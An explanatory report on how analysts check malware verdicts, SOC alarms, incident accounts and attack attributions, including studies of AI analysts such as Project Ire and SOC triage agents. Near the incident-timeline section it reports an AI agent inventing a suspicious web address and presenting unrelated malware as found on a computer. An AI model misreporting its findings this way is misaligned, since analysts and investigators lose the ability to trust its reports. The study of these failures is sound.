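The easiest check is to calculate the file's hash and look it up in a database. VirusTotal, the best-known service, also shows the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. The lookup takes seconds, and a match shows that the file is identical to one already in the database. Comparing hashes can also help to clear a file. Some analysts in Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues' research downloaded a program from its maker's website and confirmed that the hashes matched. This shows that nobody has altered the maker's file, but not that the original is harmless.

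If the lookup is inconclusive, the analyst can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records which files the program changes, which other programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Fifteen of the 21 analysts ran files for less than five minutes, mainly because they had limited computing resources. Four tended to let them run for hours. The analyst then has to separate the program's suspicious actions from what Windows and ordinary applications normally do. One interviewee said this "can trick people a lot".

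A recorded run proves that the program did something once, on one machine. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), which used data from 5.6 million computers, describes malware that behaves differently on different machines or at different times. Malware authors also try to defeat analysis, and Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, in *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, call analysing such files a daunting challenge. Many other files fail to run for reasons unrelated to evasion. One security company collected 172,612 Windows programs in a day, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that 16% of them crashed, were corrupt, lacked a component or needed a user to click on something. An empty sandbox report is therefore weak evidence that a file is harmless.

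Reading the code is the slowest check. A disassembler translates machine code into a list of instructions, and a decompiler turns those into something closer to source code, but without most of the names and comments that made the original readable. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) timed 48 people who each studied two programs of about 450 lines, one with AI help and one without. The 24 experts took an average of 65 minutes on one program and 69 on the other, and their written explanations scored 5.4 and 4.2 out of 8. At that pace, a program of 17,000 lines would take more than 40 hours.

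Analysts seldom spend that long. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues gave six analysts at the security company a sample of the files that automatic methods had failed to classify. The analysts took between 30 seconds and 90 minutes per file. The researchers calculated from the average time that a first look at all 24,000 remaining files would take 900 hours, or two and a quarter minutes each. They expected to find 5,400 to 7,600 working malicious files, or one for roughly every seven to ten minutes of work.

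These verdicts took little effort because the analysts relied heavily on other people's. For over 95% of the files that had shown clear behaviour in a sandbox, they used only the sandbox report and the VirusTotal results. Sometimes they called a file malicious simply because more than half of the antivirus engines had flagged it. The researchers say this isn't good practice, but they had asked the analysts for quick decisions. The analysts wanted a deeper examination of about a third of the files that had done nothing in the sandbox.

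### The experiment with 110 people and 20 files

Nobody knew the true answers for the security company's files, so the timings measure the analysts' speed but not their accuracy. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy with an online game for which the researchers knew the answers. The players were 72 novices, mostly students who had taken a course in the subject, and 38 experts from security companies and universities.

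Each player had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. They began each round with a blank report and could open up to 15 kinds of evidence, such as network traffic, files changed or the publisher's digital signature. They lost a point for each kind they opened that contained anything, so they had a reason to open only the evidence they thought useful.

Experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly on average and novices 13.7, while guessing would have given 10. Experts finished in 29 minutes and novices in 44. Nobody classified all 20 correctly, and years of experience did not correlate with the results. The scores are probably lower than a careful analyst would get at work, because the game rewarded people for deciding on little evidence. But the researchers made sure that every full report contained enough evidence to reach the right answer, which isn't always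 true at work.

Both groups looked most often at the same five kinds of evidence: network traffic, antivirus verdicts, processes started, file activity and the signature. Antivirus verdicts were available for only four programs, and the researchers had deliberately made them misleading for two of the four. These are the results for players who looked at the verdicts.

| Program | Engines that flagged it | Experts who were right | Novices who were right |
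|---|---|---|---|
| A trojan | 10 | 29 of 31 | 59 of 64 |
| Dell's backup program | 0 | 27 of 29 | 57 of 63 |
| WinDirStat, which shows what is filling a disk | 5, all wrong | 23 of 28 | 20 of 61 |
| Spyware | 0, all wrong | 28 of 28 | 49 of 61 |

Two-thirds of the novices accepted the engines' false verdict that WinDirStat was malicious. The file activity was good evidence against it, because the program read many files but wrote none, whereas ransomware has to overwrite the files it holds for ransom. Most experts noticed this or found another reason to reject the verdict.

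More than 90% of the experts correctly judged TeamViewer harmless, and between 70% and 90% recognised NanoCore as malicious. One clue was that NanoCore contacted an internet address with "phone" in its name, though the program had nothing to do with phone calls. Most experts were wrong about a harmless program that the researchers had written. It opened websites when the user pressed certain keys, so it had to monitor the keyboard, as spyware that records passwords does. The experts who called it malicious may have understood everything it did and misjudged only its purpose.

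Players also made more mistakes on harmless programs than on malicious ones. Experts misjudged an average of 2.3 of the 9 harmless programs (26%) and 1.7 of the 11 malicious ones (15%), although the difference was statistically significant only for novices. An analyst has to find an innocent explanation for everything a program does before judging it harmless, while one suspicious action can be enough to judge it malicious.

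People weren't reliable judges of their own verdicts either. About half of the players in each group made more mistakes than the number of answers they said they were unsure of, so rechecking only those answers would miss some of the errors.

### Antivirus verdicts as an answer key

Researchers usually need thousands of files to test a malware detector, and they often take the verdicts from VirusTotal instead of carefully verifying each file. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used the service. Because VirusTotal's antivirus engines often disagree, researchers combine their verdicts, for example by calling a file malicious if at least five engines flag it.

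The verdict on a file can change over time. For *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the verdicts on more than 14,000 files daily for a year, because nobody knew when a verdict had become stable enough to trust. However, when Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues rechecked their collection after a year, changes in antivirus labels had affected only 3.5% of it. Verdicts are likely to be least stable for new malware, which is also what people most want a detector to recognise.

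Agreement between engines can be misleading too. Zhu and colleagues found that the verdicts of some groups of engines are strongly correlated, so researchers shouldn't count them as independent votes. If a rule requires five engines to flag a file, and four of them usually copy the fifth, one mistake by the fifth could be enough to label a harmless file as malware.

Errors in the answer key distort any accuracy figure based on it. If a detector is right with probability *a*, the key is wrong with probability *e*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the detector's measured accuracy is

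*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The second term covers files that the detector and the key both get wrong, and on which they therefore agree. With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05, the detector scores 90.5%, below its true accuracy of 95%. But a detector that had learned to copy every mistake in the key would score 100% while being right only 95% of the time. This is a risk when the same engines supply both the training examples and the test answers.

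Researchers can reduce these errors by keeping only files on which the engines largely agree, but that makes the test easier. Aonzo and colleagues trained two conventional machine-learning programs on 21,944 files. More than 21 engines had flagged each malicious file, and at most three had flagged each harmless one. On held-out files from this collection, both programs ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. In the game, which included deliberately difficult cases, they classified 17 and 16 of the 20 programs correctly, about as well as the average expert. Twenty files are too few for a precise comparison, but the near-perfect scores on the easier collection clearly did not predict performance on the hard cases well.

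### Project Ire's verdicts and its evidence

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an AI system that reverse-engineers a file without being told where it came from. A language model uses sandboxes, decompilers and other tools to examine the program one function at a time, then writes a report and classifies the file as malicious or benign. Microsoft notes that malware classification has no "computable validator", a program that could confirm the verdict the way a memory-error detector confirms a crash, so the final check is expert review.

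Microsoft first tried the system on Windows drivers, programs that let the operating system work with hardware. It caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged drivers that were malicious, was 98%, but about half of the drivers in the test were malicious. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 30%. The malicious examples came from a database of drivers that attackers have used to get past security controls, some of which may not have been written to do harm.

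The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for expert review. Precision was 0.89, recall was 0.26, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. Microsoft doesn't give the number of malicious files, but these rates imply that about 55% of the files were malicious. For 4,000 files, the results would be roughly as follows.

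| | Called malicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 580 | 1,640 |
| Harmless files | 70 | 1,710 |

Project Ire was therefore usually right when it called a file malicious, but about half of the files it called benign were malware. If Microsoft had accepted all the malicious verdicts without review, the experts' queue would have shrunk by only about 650 files, or 16%. Microsoft's undated project page, *Project Ire*, repeats the driver results but not these.

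Project Ire keeps a log for reviewers, called a "chain of evidence", that connects each claim in its report to something it found in the file. One published report, on a tool that shuts down antivirus software, identifies the function that searches the running programs for antivirus products and the function that stops them. A reviewer can open both functions and confirm what they do. Since few legitimate programs stop antivirus software, the evidence also supports the verdict that the file is malicious.

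Another report lists a function that requests web pages and says that malware commonly uses this ability to receive commands or steal data. A reviewer can easily confirm that the program has this function, but web browsers have one too, so its presence doesn't show whether the program makes requests for a bad purpose. The report also describes the program interfering with other processes, which is much stronger evidence that it is malicious.

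A separate tool compares the report's claims with the evidence log and with statements from Microsoft's own reverse engineers. It found an error in the antivirus example, where Project Ire had mislabelled an ordinary function as a defence against analysis. Checking a report's claims should be fairly quick. Basque and colleagues timed experts, who spent a total of about five minutes on each function, so checking three named functions might take 15 minutes. A reviewer would have to read the rest of the program to find out whether the system overlooked something.

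### Newer AI analysts

More recent tests show rapid progress in working out what a program does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such test, SRE-Bench. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines each, and turning them into 262 binaries, many protected against analysis. Because the experts wrote the programs, a computer can mark the answers. In August 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every question correctly for 31.5% of the binaries.

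Two months later, *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reported OpenAI's result that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% in one attempt. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9%, well above the earlier figure, so the test conditions must have differed, but GPT-6 Astra still did far better than Sol under the same conditions. The improvement is in the judgment that is easiest to check. Even a perfect analysis of a remote-control program can't establish whether the computer's owner agreed to it.

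Analysts can also test some AI results by running them. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer rebuilt source code for a backdoor, a program that gives attackers hidden access, from its binary. An analyst could compile such code and compare its behaviour with the original's. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (2026) had Claude read a piece of malware and write eight rules for detecting it. When he had the malware run in a sandbox, four of the rules failed to detect it. Claude corrected them and all eight then worked, for about 36 cents in cloud-computing fees. Botelho works for a company that sells detection tools, and rules adjusted to one piece of malware may still miss related malware.

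There is much less evidence on how accurately AI judges whether a file is malicious. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists only two papers under malware analysis and detection, and one is partly about fooling detectors.

*MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested whether basing a verdict on separate claims, which a person can inspect, makes it more accurate. Six language models each judged 1,195 files in two ways, using the same evidence. In one, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims about the file, and a fixed formula turned them into a score. The formula multiplies a weight for each claim's type by a number for the claim's severity, then adds the results. A remote-control program might get 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75 for using sensitive system functions, 1.0 for containing network addresses and −1.5 for a trusted signature,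 a total of 2.25. The formula compares the total with thresholds for "suspicious" and "malicious".

The direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The loss may be due to this particular formula, since Choi chose the weights in advance and a sum can't represent how one fact changes the meaning of another. With the claims, a reviewer can see exactly how each one affected the score, and can change the formula and recalculate old verdicts without running the model again. But no experts checked whether the claims were true, and Choi didn't measure whether they helped analysts.

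### Whether AI explanations help or mislead people

Basque and colleagues ran the closest test of how AI explanations affect the person reading the code. The AI could summarise a function, suggest names for its parts or look for vulnerabilities. The experiment measured how fast people gained understanding by the points their written explanations earned per minute of work. By that measure, novices were about twice as fast with the AI and roughly matched the experts, while experts improved very little. Experts with the AI got through standard algorithms much faster, but they took more than three times as long as experts without it on two functions specific to the program.

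False claims were rare but time-consuming. Three participants reported a memory flaw that the AI had suggested but that did not exist, and each spent at least 231% more time than average on the function involved. People who used the vulnerability search more often tended to understand the program less well, though they may have used it because they were already stuck.

These results may not apply to reviewing a malware verdict. The programs were harmless exercises, the participants couldn't run them, and the models were from the GPT-4o generation, far weaker than today's. A better model would probably make fewer false claims, but its remaining errors might be harder to notice. Microsoft's two accounts of Project Ire don't report how long reviewers take with its chain of evidence, or how often they accept a wrong verdict because of it.

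In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises human analysts to verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions, even when an AI agent plans and does all the other work. He also recommends hiding earlier reports on a file from the agent, because it may reuse their conclusions. If it did, agreement between the agent and an earlier report would count as only one opinion, as it does when antivirus engines copy each other.

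## Checking alarms and accounts of an intrusion

The people who watch over an organisation's network usually start with records of what its computers have done, rather than with a file as a malware analyst does, and have to work out whether somebody has broken in. They work in a security operations centre (SOC), which collects the logs of computers, firewalls and other equipment in one place. Software compares the logs with rules describing suspicious activity, such as one machine trying to connect to hundreds of others, and raises an alarm when something matches. A junior analyst triages the alarm, either closing it as harmless or escalating it to more experienced colleagues.

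### Two alarms about a scan

On 10 November 2021, the security operations center (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois received an alarm that one of its servers was scanning 250 outside computers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the case. Logs from just before the scan show that an outside address connected to the server's misconfigured database program at 3:42 a.m. and that the server downloaded three files two minutes later. The SOC blocked access to the server and confirmed that at least one of the files was malicious, which established that this was an attack.

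Organisations also scan their own networks for weaknesses. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six past cases from their own network. One case was a set of 15 alarms about an internal machine probing others. The firewall logs alone were also consistent with an intruder looking for the next target. But the company's equipment database listed the machine as its Nessus server, which runs scheduled security scans, and all 12 analysts correctly dismissed the alarms.

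As with a suspicious file, one malicious action can be enough to confirm an intrusion, but an innocent explanation has to account for everything the machine did. An intruder who had taken over the Nessus server could have set off the same alarms, so a careful analyst would also check who had logged in and whether a scan was due. Ruling out an intrusion therefore tends to take longer than confirming one, unless the innocent explanation has already been recorded.

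In a Microsoft trial (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), security analysts judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts working without AI took 2.4 minutes on average to judge a harmless email and 1.9 minutes to judge a malicious one. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but at that speed the analysts would have judged 25 emails in under a minute.) The difference is modest, and an email is simpler than most network alarms.

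Analysts often reach the right verdict without being able to justify it. In the European study, 60 of the 72 verdicts were right, but only 22 of those 60 came with a sound explanation. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed alarms about software developers' network traffic, but only one could say why the traffic was harmless. Someone reading the other ten analysts' notes would have had to investigate the alarms again. Participants had about five minutes per case, and many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database.

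### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. The share of alarms that are set off by attacks is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), the same formula used earlier for the share of accepted claims that are right. Here p is the share of events that are attacks (0.00002), s is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and f is the share of harmless events that do. For a detector that catches every attack (s = 1), the formula gives these results:

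| Harmless events that set off an alarm (f) | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

If a detector correctly ignored 99.9% of harmless events, 98% of its alarms would still be false. Catching more attacks hardly helps. If the detector in the top row caught only 70% of attacks, its share of real alarms would fall from 67% to 58%. For half of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could raise false alarms on at most one in 50,000 harmless events.

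Axelsson also points out that when there is no alarm, there is almost certainly no attack, however bad the detector is. On this network, a detector that never went off would be right 99.998% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that about 0.01% of the 115 million alarms NCSA's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022 were connected with successful attacks. The monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alarms a day. At one minute each, even 24,000 would take 400 hours, and the SOC has nine members. A router now handles some alarms automatically by blocking the addresses involved. One attack can cause many alarms, so finding an attack is somewhat easier than picking out one alarm in 10,000. The break-in through the database program set off about 1,100 alarms, and an analyst needed to follow up only one of them to find it.

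### Alarms that are correct but harmless

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security operations center (SOC) staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That figure was the analyst's impression, not a measurement, and interviewees meant different things by "false positive".

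Some alarms are false because the rule is poor. One customer sold folding tables called drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. In other cases, the rule works as intended but the organisation has a good reason for the activity. Analysts call these alarms benign triggers. A rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided not to update. The interviewees thought most of their "false positives" were benign triggers. Yang and colleagues later classed 49% of NCSA's alarms as benign triggers and at least 27% as real attacks that had failed.

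A more accurate detector would reject the folding tables but would still report the outdated Java. Somebody has to know what the organisation allows, which may not be in any log. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that the networking team, who sat next to them, had installed a new security tool. SOCs that work for outside customers can have more trouble, because some customers won't share diagrams of their networks. Their analysts also tend to forward doubtful alarms to be safe, so the customer has to check them.

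### AI systems that close alarms

Vendors increasingly market AI that triages alarms on its own, but there is little research on its use in practice (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The 45 analysts studied in *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) mostly used language models to interpret data and gather context. Two more recent tests measured how many attacks an AI system dismisses when it decides by itself.

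| System | Real attack alarms dismissed | Harmless alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simplest method | 91 of 225 (40%) | About 1 of 1,022 |
| AIDA, also using GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 (3%) | About 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| Amazon Web Services' agent | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report the GPT-4.1 results in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They gave the model, released in April 2025, one alarm at a time and let it search four days of recorded network activity. They tried five common ways of organising its work. The simplest, a few searches followed by a verdict, missed the fewest attacks, and the worst missed 70%.

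The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. Across the five methods, it dismissed 1,148 alarms for which no search had returned anything, and 211 of those alarms (18%) came from attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of all the alarms in the test, so these dismissals were no better than closing alarms at random. When the model was asked to review its own verdicts, it introduced more errors than it corrected. With one method it corrected 16 and introduced 79, and with another it corrected 25 and introduced 132.

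Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these mistakes. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second, which can't see the first agent's private reasoning, challenges the verdict, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alarm only if it has evidence of an innocent cause or has searched thoroughly enough. With AIDA, an analyst would have had to read 230 alarms instead of 1,247. However, the researchers tested AIDA on the same alarms they had used to find the failures that guided its design, and 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from two kinds of website scanning, so it may well miss more attacks elsewhere.

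*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's own agent on simulations based on past incidents. The paper says human analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those analysts judged different cases. Of the alarms the agent escalated, 84% were real, but attacks made up 60% of the simulations. If only one alarm in a hundred came from an attack, the same error rates would mean that less than 4% of escalated alarms were real.

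*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent in daily use at a university's security operations center. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst made the decision. Across 108 alarms, analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Most disagreements arose because the agent was unsure. It called 40 alarms uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless, including 15 about a type of private connection that they knew students often set up. The agent had no way to look this up.

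The three main users estimated that the AI saved them 30% to 50% of their time. Two of them closed alarms faster than they said they could by hand, but the third's records show no clear saving. Nobody judged the alarms independently, so these results don't measure how often the final verdicts were right.

### Dismissed attacks

If an analyst or an AI system escalates a harmless alarm, a colleague usually discovers the mistake while investigating it. But when somebody closes an alarm about a real attack, normally nobody looks at it again. The SOC may not learn of the mistake until the attacker does visible damage, and until then the alarm stays in its records as correctly closed. Escalated alarms can also go uninvestigated. In 2013 a SOC in Bangalore escalated an alarm about malware at the American retailer Target, and the company's team in Minneapolis ignored it.

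The share of dismissals that are right is a poor guide to this risk, for the reason Axelsson gave. GPT-4.1's simplest method was right about 92% of the alarms it dismissed but missed 40% of the attacks. If attacks were rarer, the 92% would be higher, even though the method would be no better at finding them. A system that learns from analysts' past decisions can also learn their mistakes. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alarms automatically. If the analysts wrongly closed an alarm about an attack, AACT would learn from it as an example of a harmless alarm.

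In Microsoft's trial, Bono tested what happens when people look at the AI's dismissals. The 167 analysts each judged 25 emails, and some saw the AI's verdicts. The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. When a planted verdict called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI.

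Microsoft's product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono defends this partly by arguing that analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway, so showing them adds little. It also saves time. Analysts who read only the emails the AI flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute, assuming the AI made no mistakes, and about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. But analysts without AI caught 83% of the same malicious emails, which is also a reason to have people check some of the dismissed emails without seeing the AI's verdict.

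Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alarms can reveal missed attacks, but the sample has to be large if missed attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC dismisses 10,000 alarms a month and 10 of them are attacks. If reviewers recheck 300 at random, at ten minutes each, they spend 50 hours and have about a 26% chance of including at least one attack. For a 95% chance, they would need to spend more than 430 hours rechecking about 2,600 alarms. They can improve the odds by concentrating on weakly supported dismissals, such as those made after a search found nothing. But reviewing alarms cannot find an attack that didn't set one off, and NCSA's network alarms could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks against it between 2018 and 2022.

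### Checking an incident timeline

Once a SOC has confirmed an intrusion, investigators write an account of it for managers, auditors and lawyers. The account combines events that somebody can look up in a log with claims about how those events are connected. An account of the NCSA break-in might include these four statements.

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| An outside address connected to the database program at 3:42 a.m. | Find the entry in the connection log |
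| The server downloaded three files at 3:44 a.m. | Find the entries for the downloads |
| The attacker got in through the database program | Look for other ways in, such as a stolen password or an earlier break-in |
| The attacker took over no other server | Examine every server the attacker could have reached |

A reader with access to the logs can check the first two in minutes. The others may require a new investigation. NCSA detected 66% of the successful attacks on its systems on the day they happened, but investigating an attack took an average of 53 calendar days. In the database case, the staff restored a copy of the server to examine it six weeks after the break-in.

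In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested AI-written summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that summaries the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but that working with the AI could save analysts effort and make the summaries more readable.

The university's analysts were reluctant to use their AI's reports until they could check the evidence quickly. At first the AI searched other security services and described what it found, and analysts wanted to repeat the searches themselves. They used it for only three alarms in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each results page, which the language model could not have invented. Use rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later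 reports. However, the AI once made up a suspicious web address in its text, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

Genuine evidence, such as a screenshot, can be used to support a false account of an intrusion. One alarm concerned a computer that had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware uses such sites, so the alarm included a link to an example of that malware as background. The AI looked up the example, correctly found that it was malicious, and reported it as though it were on the computer. There was no evidence connecting the malware to the computer, but a reader who checked only the lookup would have found nothing wrong.

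Checking citations also doesn't reveal what an account leaves out. Begimher and colleagues' security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each simulated attack should uncover beyond the alarm. Amazon's agent recognised 97% of the attacks but reported 42% of these facts. A program matched the agent's findings to the lists by wording, so it may have missed some that the agent expressed differently. Two engineers gave the same verdict in 94% of cases, but their lists of expected findings overlapped by only 81% on average.

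## Checking a claim about who was behind an attack

In the NCSA break-in, the logs recorded the outside address that connected to the server, but not who was using it. Intruders often rent or hijack other people's computers, so an address rarely identifies the intruder. A statement that a particular government carried out an attack usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually holds the evidence |
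|---|---|---|
| This attack matches earlier ones | Shared code, servers, targets and habits | Victims and security companies |
| These people carried it out | Account registrations, reused nicknames, photographs, slips that reveal a real address | Internet companies, police and sometimes the public |
| This government ordered it | Intercepted calls and emails, informants, satellite images | Intelligence agencies |

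Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, similarly separate technical questions about how an attack worked from operational questions about the attacker's profile and strategic questions about who is responsible and why. An investigator can often find out from files and logs how the intruders got in, but has to infer their motive, so Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as the questions become more political.

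### From a matching attack to a government

Attackers reuse software and servers because replacing them takes time and money. Rare code that appears in two attacks can be good evidence that they have the same source. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available. But Rid and Buchanan also cite a finding by the security company FireEye that one supplier had provided the same software to several hacking groups. In such a case, a real match identifies the supplier rather than the attacker.

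AI may make these matches harder to find. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes seven remote-control programs that the security company Bitdefender attributes to one spying group. Two have the same overall design but are written in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects the group had AI write both from one specification, though it concedes that the resemblance is not conclusive. An attacker who can easily rewrite everything has less reason to reuse code, and Uren expects grouping attacks to become a lot harder. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) is subtitled "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", where TTP stands for an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. "Collapse" seems premature for Bitdefender's case, since the company was able to group the seven programs.

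The skill shown in an attack is also a weaker clue to who was behind it than it used to be. Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that few governments had the means to build and test Stuxnet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation.

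Investigators often depend on somebody's carelessness to name the people involved. In 2014, Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike began with the nickname "cpyy", which a hacker had used in several break-ins. Registration records connected it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings, and Hartley matched the buildings to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but add that FireEye and the Russian security company Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online identities. A reader could check part of Hartley's work by comparing the photographs with the headquarters.

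Even when investigators know who the attackers are, they may not know who employs them. Anthropic traced one operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scouted foreign governments' networks and collected material that fitted the priorities of a state intelligence service, but all its hands-on break-ins were against Chinese victims. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't name a government body that ordered it. These facts could fit contractors working for the state or students hoping to impress an employer.

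*Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how governments can hide their involvement in an attack by delegating it to people who don't officially work for them. When investigators lack evidence of who directed an attack, they may rely on prejudice instead. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without evidence of a link, that Iran directed them.

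Intelligence agencies have more ways to close that gap. In 1998, American investigators discovered that spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The digital traces alone did not establish who was responsible. The military's investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they searched for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

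### Why checking an attribution is expensive

An analyst can confirm a crash by rerunning the input that caused it, but rerunning an attacker's malware reveals little about who was behind the attack, because the malware will do the same thing whoever sent it. To check the attribution, someone has to go back through the evidence and look for other explanations. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a second team might repeat the whole process when the stakes are high enough, which could take as much expert time as the original investigation.

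The second team would also have to consider whether the attacker planted the evidence. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, partly on the basis of their working hours. The hackers had set their software to contact its control servers only during the Shanghai working day, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan say such patterns are easy to fake, as are language clues such as the Spanish slang that Kaspersky's researchers found in a spying program called Careto. They still consider both useful as support for other evidence.

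Comparing one company's conclusions with another's takes further work, because companies group attacks differently and give the groups different names. One company's APT1, for example, is also known as the Comment Crew. Anthropic labeled a Russian-speaking attacker GTG-20006 and said its attribution was consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that others call APT29 or Cozy Bear. These labels are conventions, like the family names of malware, and one company may have copied another's label.

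Many attributions are never independently tested. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls attribution tedious but notes that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. That shows that they can reach conclusions, but not how often those conclusions are right. A confession, a defector or a trial might reveal who was responsible years later, but investigators can't count on one.

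### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies distinguish how likely a judgment is from how good the evidence for it is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence levels describe the evidence:

- High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on good information from several sources.
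- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or that its sources are doubtful.

The agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election warned that even high-confidence judgments might be wrong. Agencies can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about how well the evidence supports it. In the same assessment, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

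Security companies use similar words without having to follow the agencies' rules. Bitdefender, for example, has "medium confidence" that the group with the seven programs is a "China-nexus actor". A reader has to work out what "medium" means and whether "nexus" refers to a government department, a contractor, or some other connection.

In principle, people could test such confidence labels by counting how often past judgments were right, but they would need many cases with known answers. If 20 of an agency's high-confidence attributions had known answers and 18 were right, its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The 20 cases would probably not be typical either, because careless attackers are easier to identify.

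### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware that security companies named Olympic Destroyer disabled computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), the malware shut down display monitors, among other things. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reported that it also reached a technology contractor in France and two ski-resort hotels.

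Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that some people suspected Russia because its athletes had been banned for state-sponsored doping, while others attributed the malware to China or North Korea. Part of the malware resembled a program used by Lazarus, a hacking group that investigators link to North Korea, but Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, described the similarity as no more than a weak link. Both programs overwrote files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the Lazarus program also renamed each file and then deleted it.

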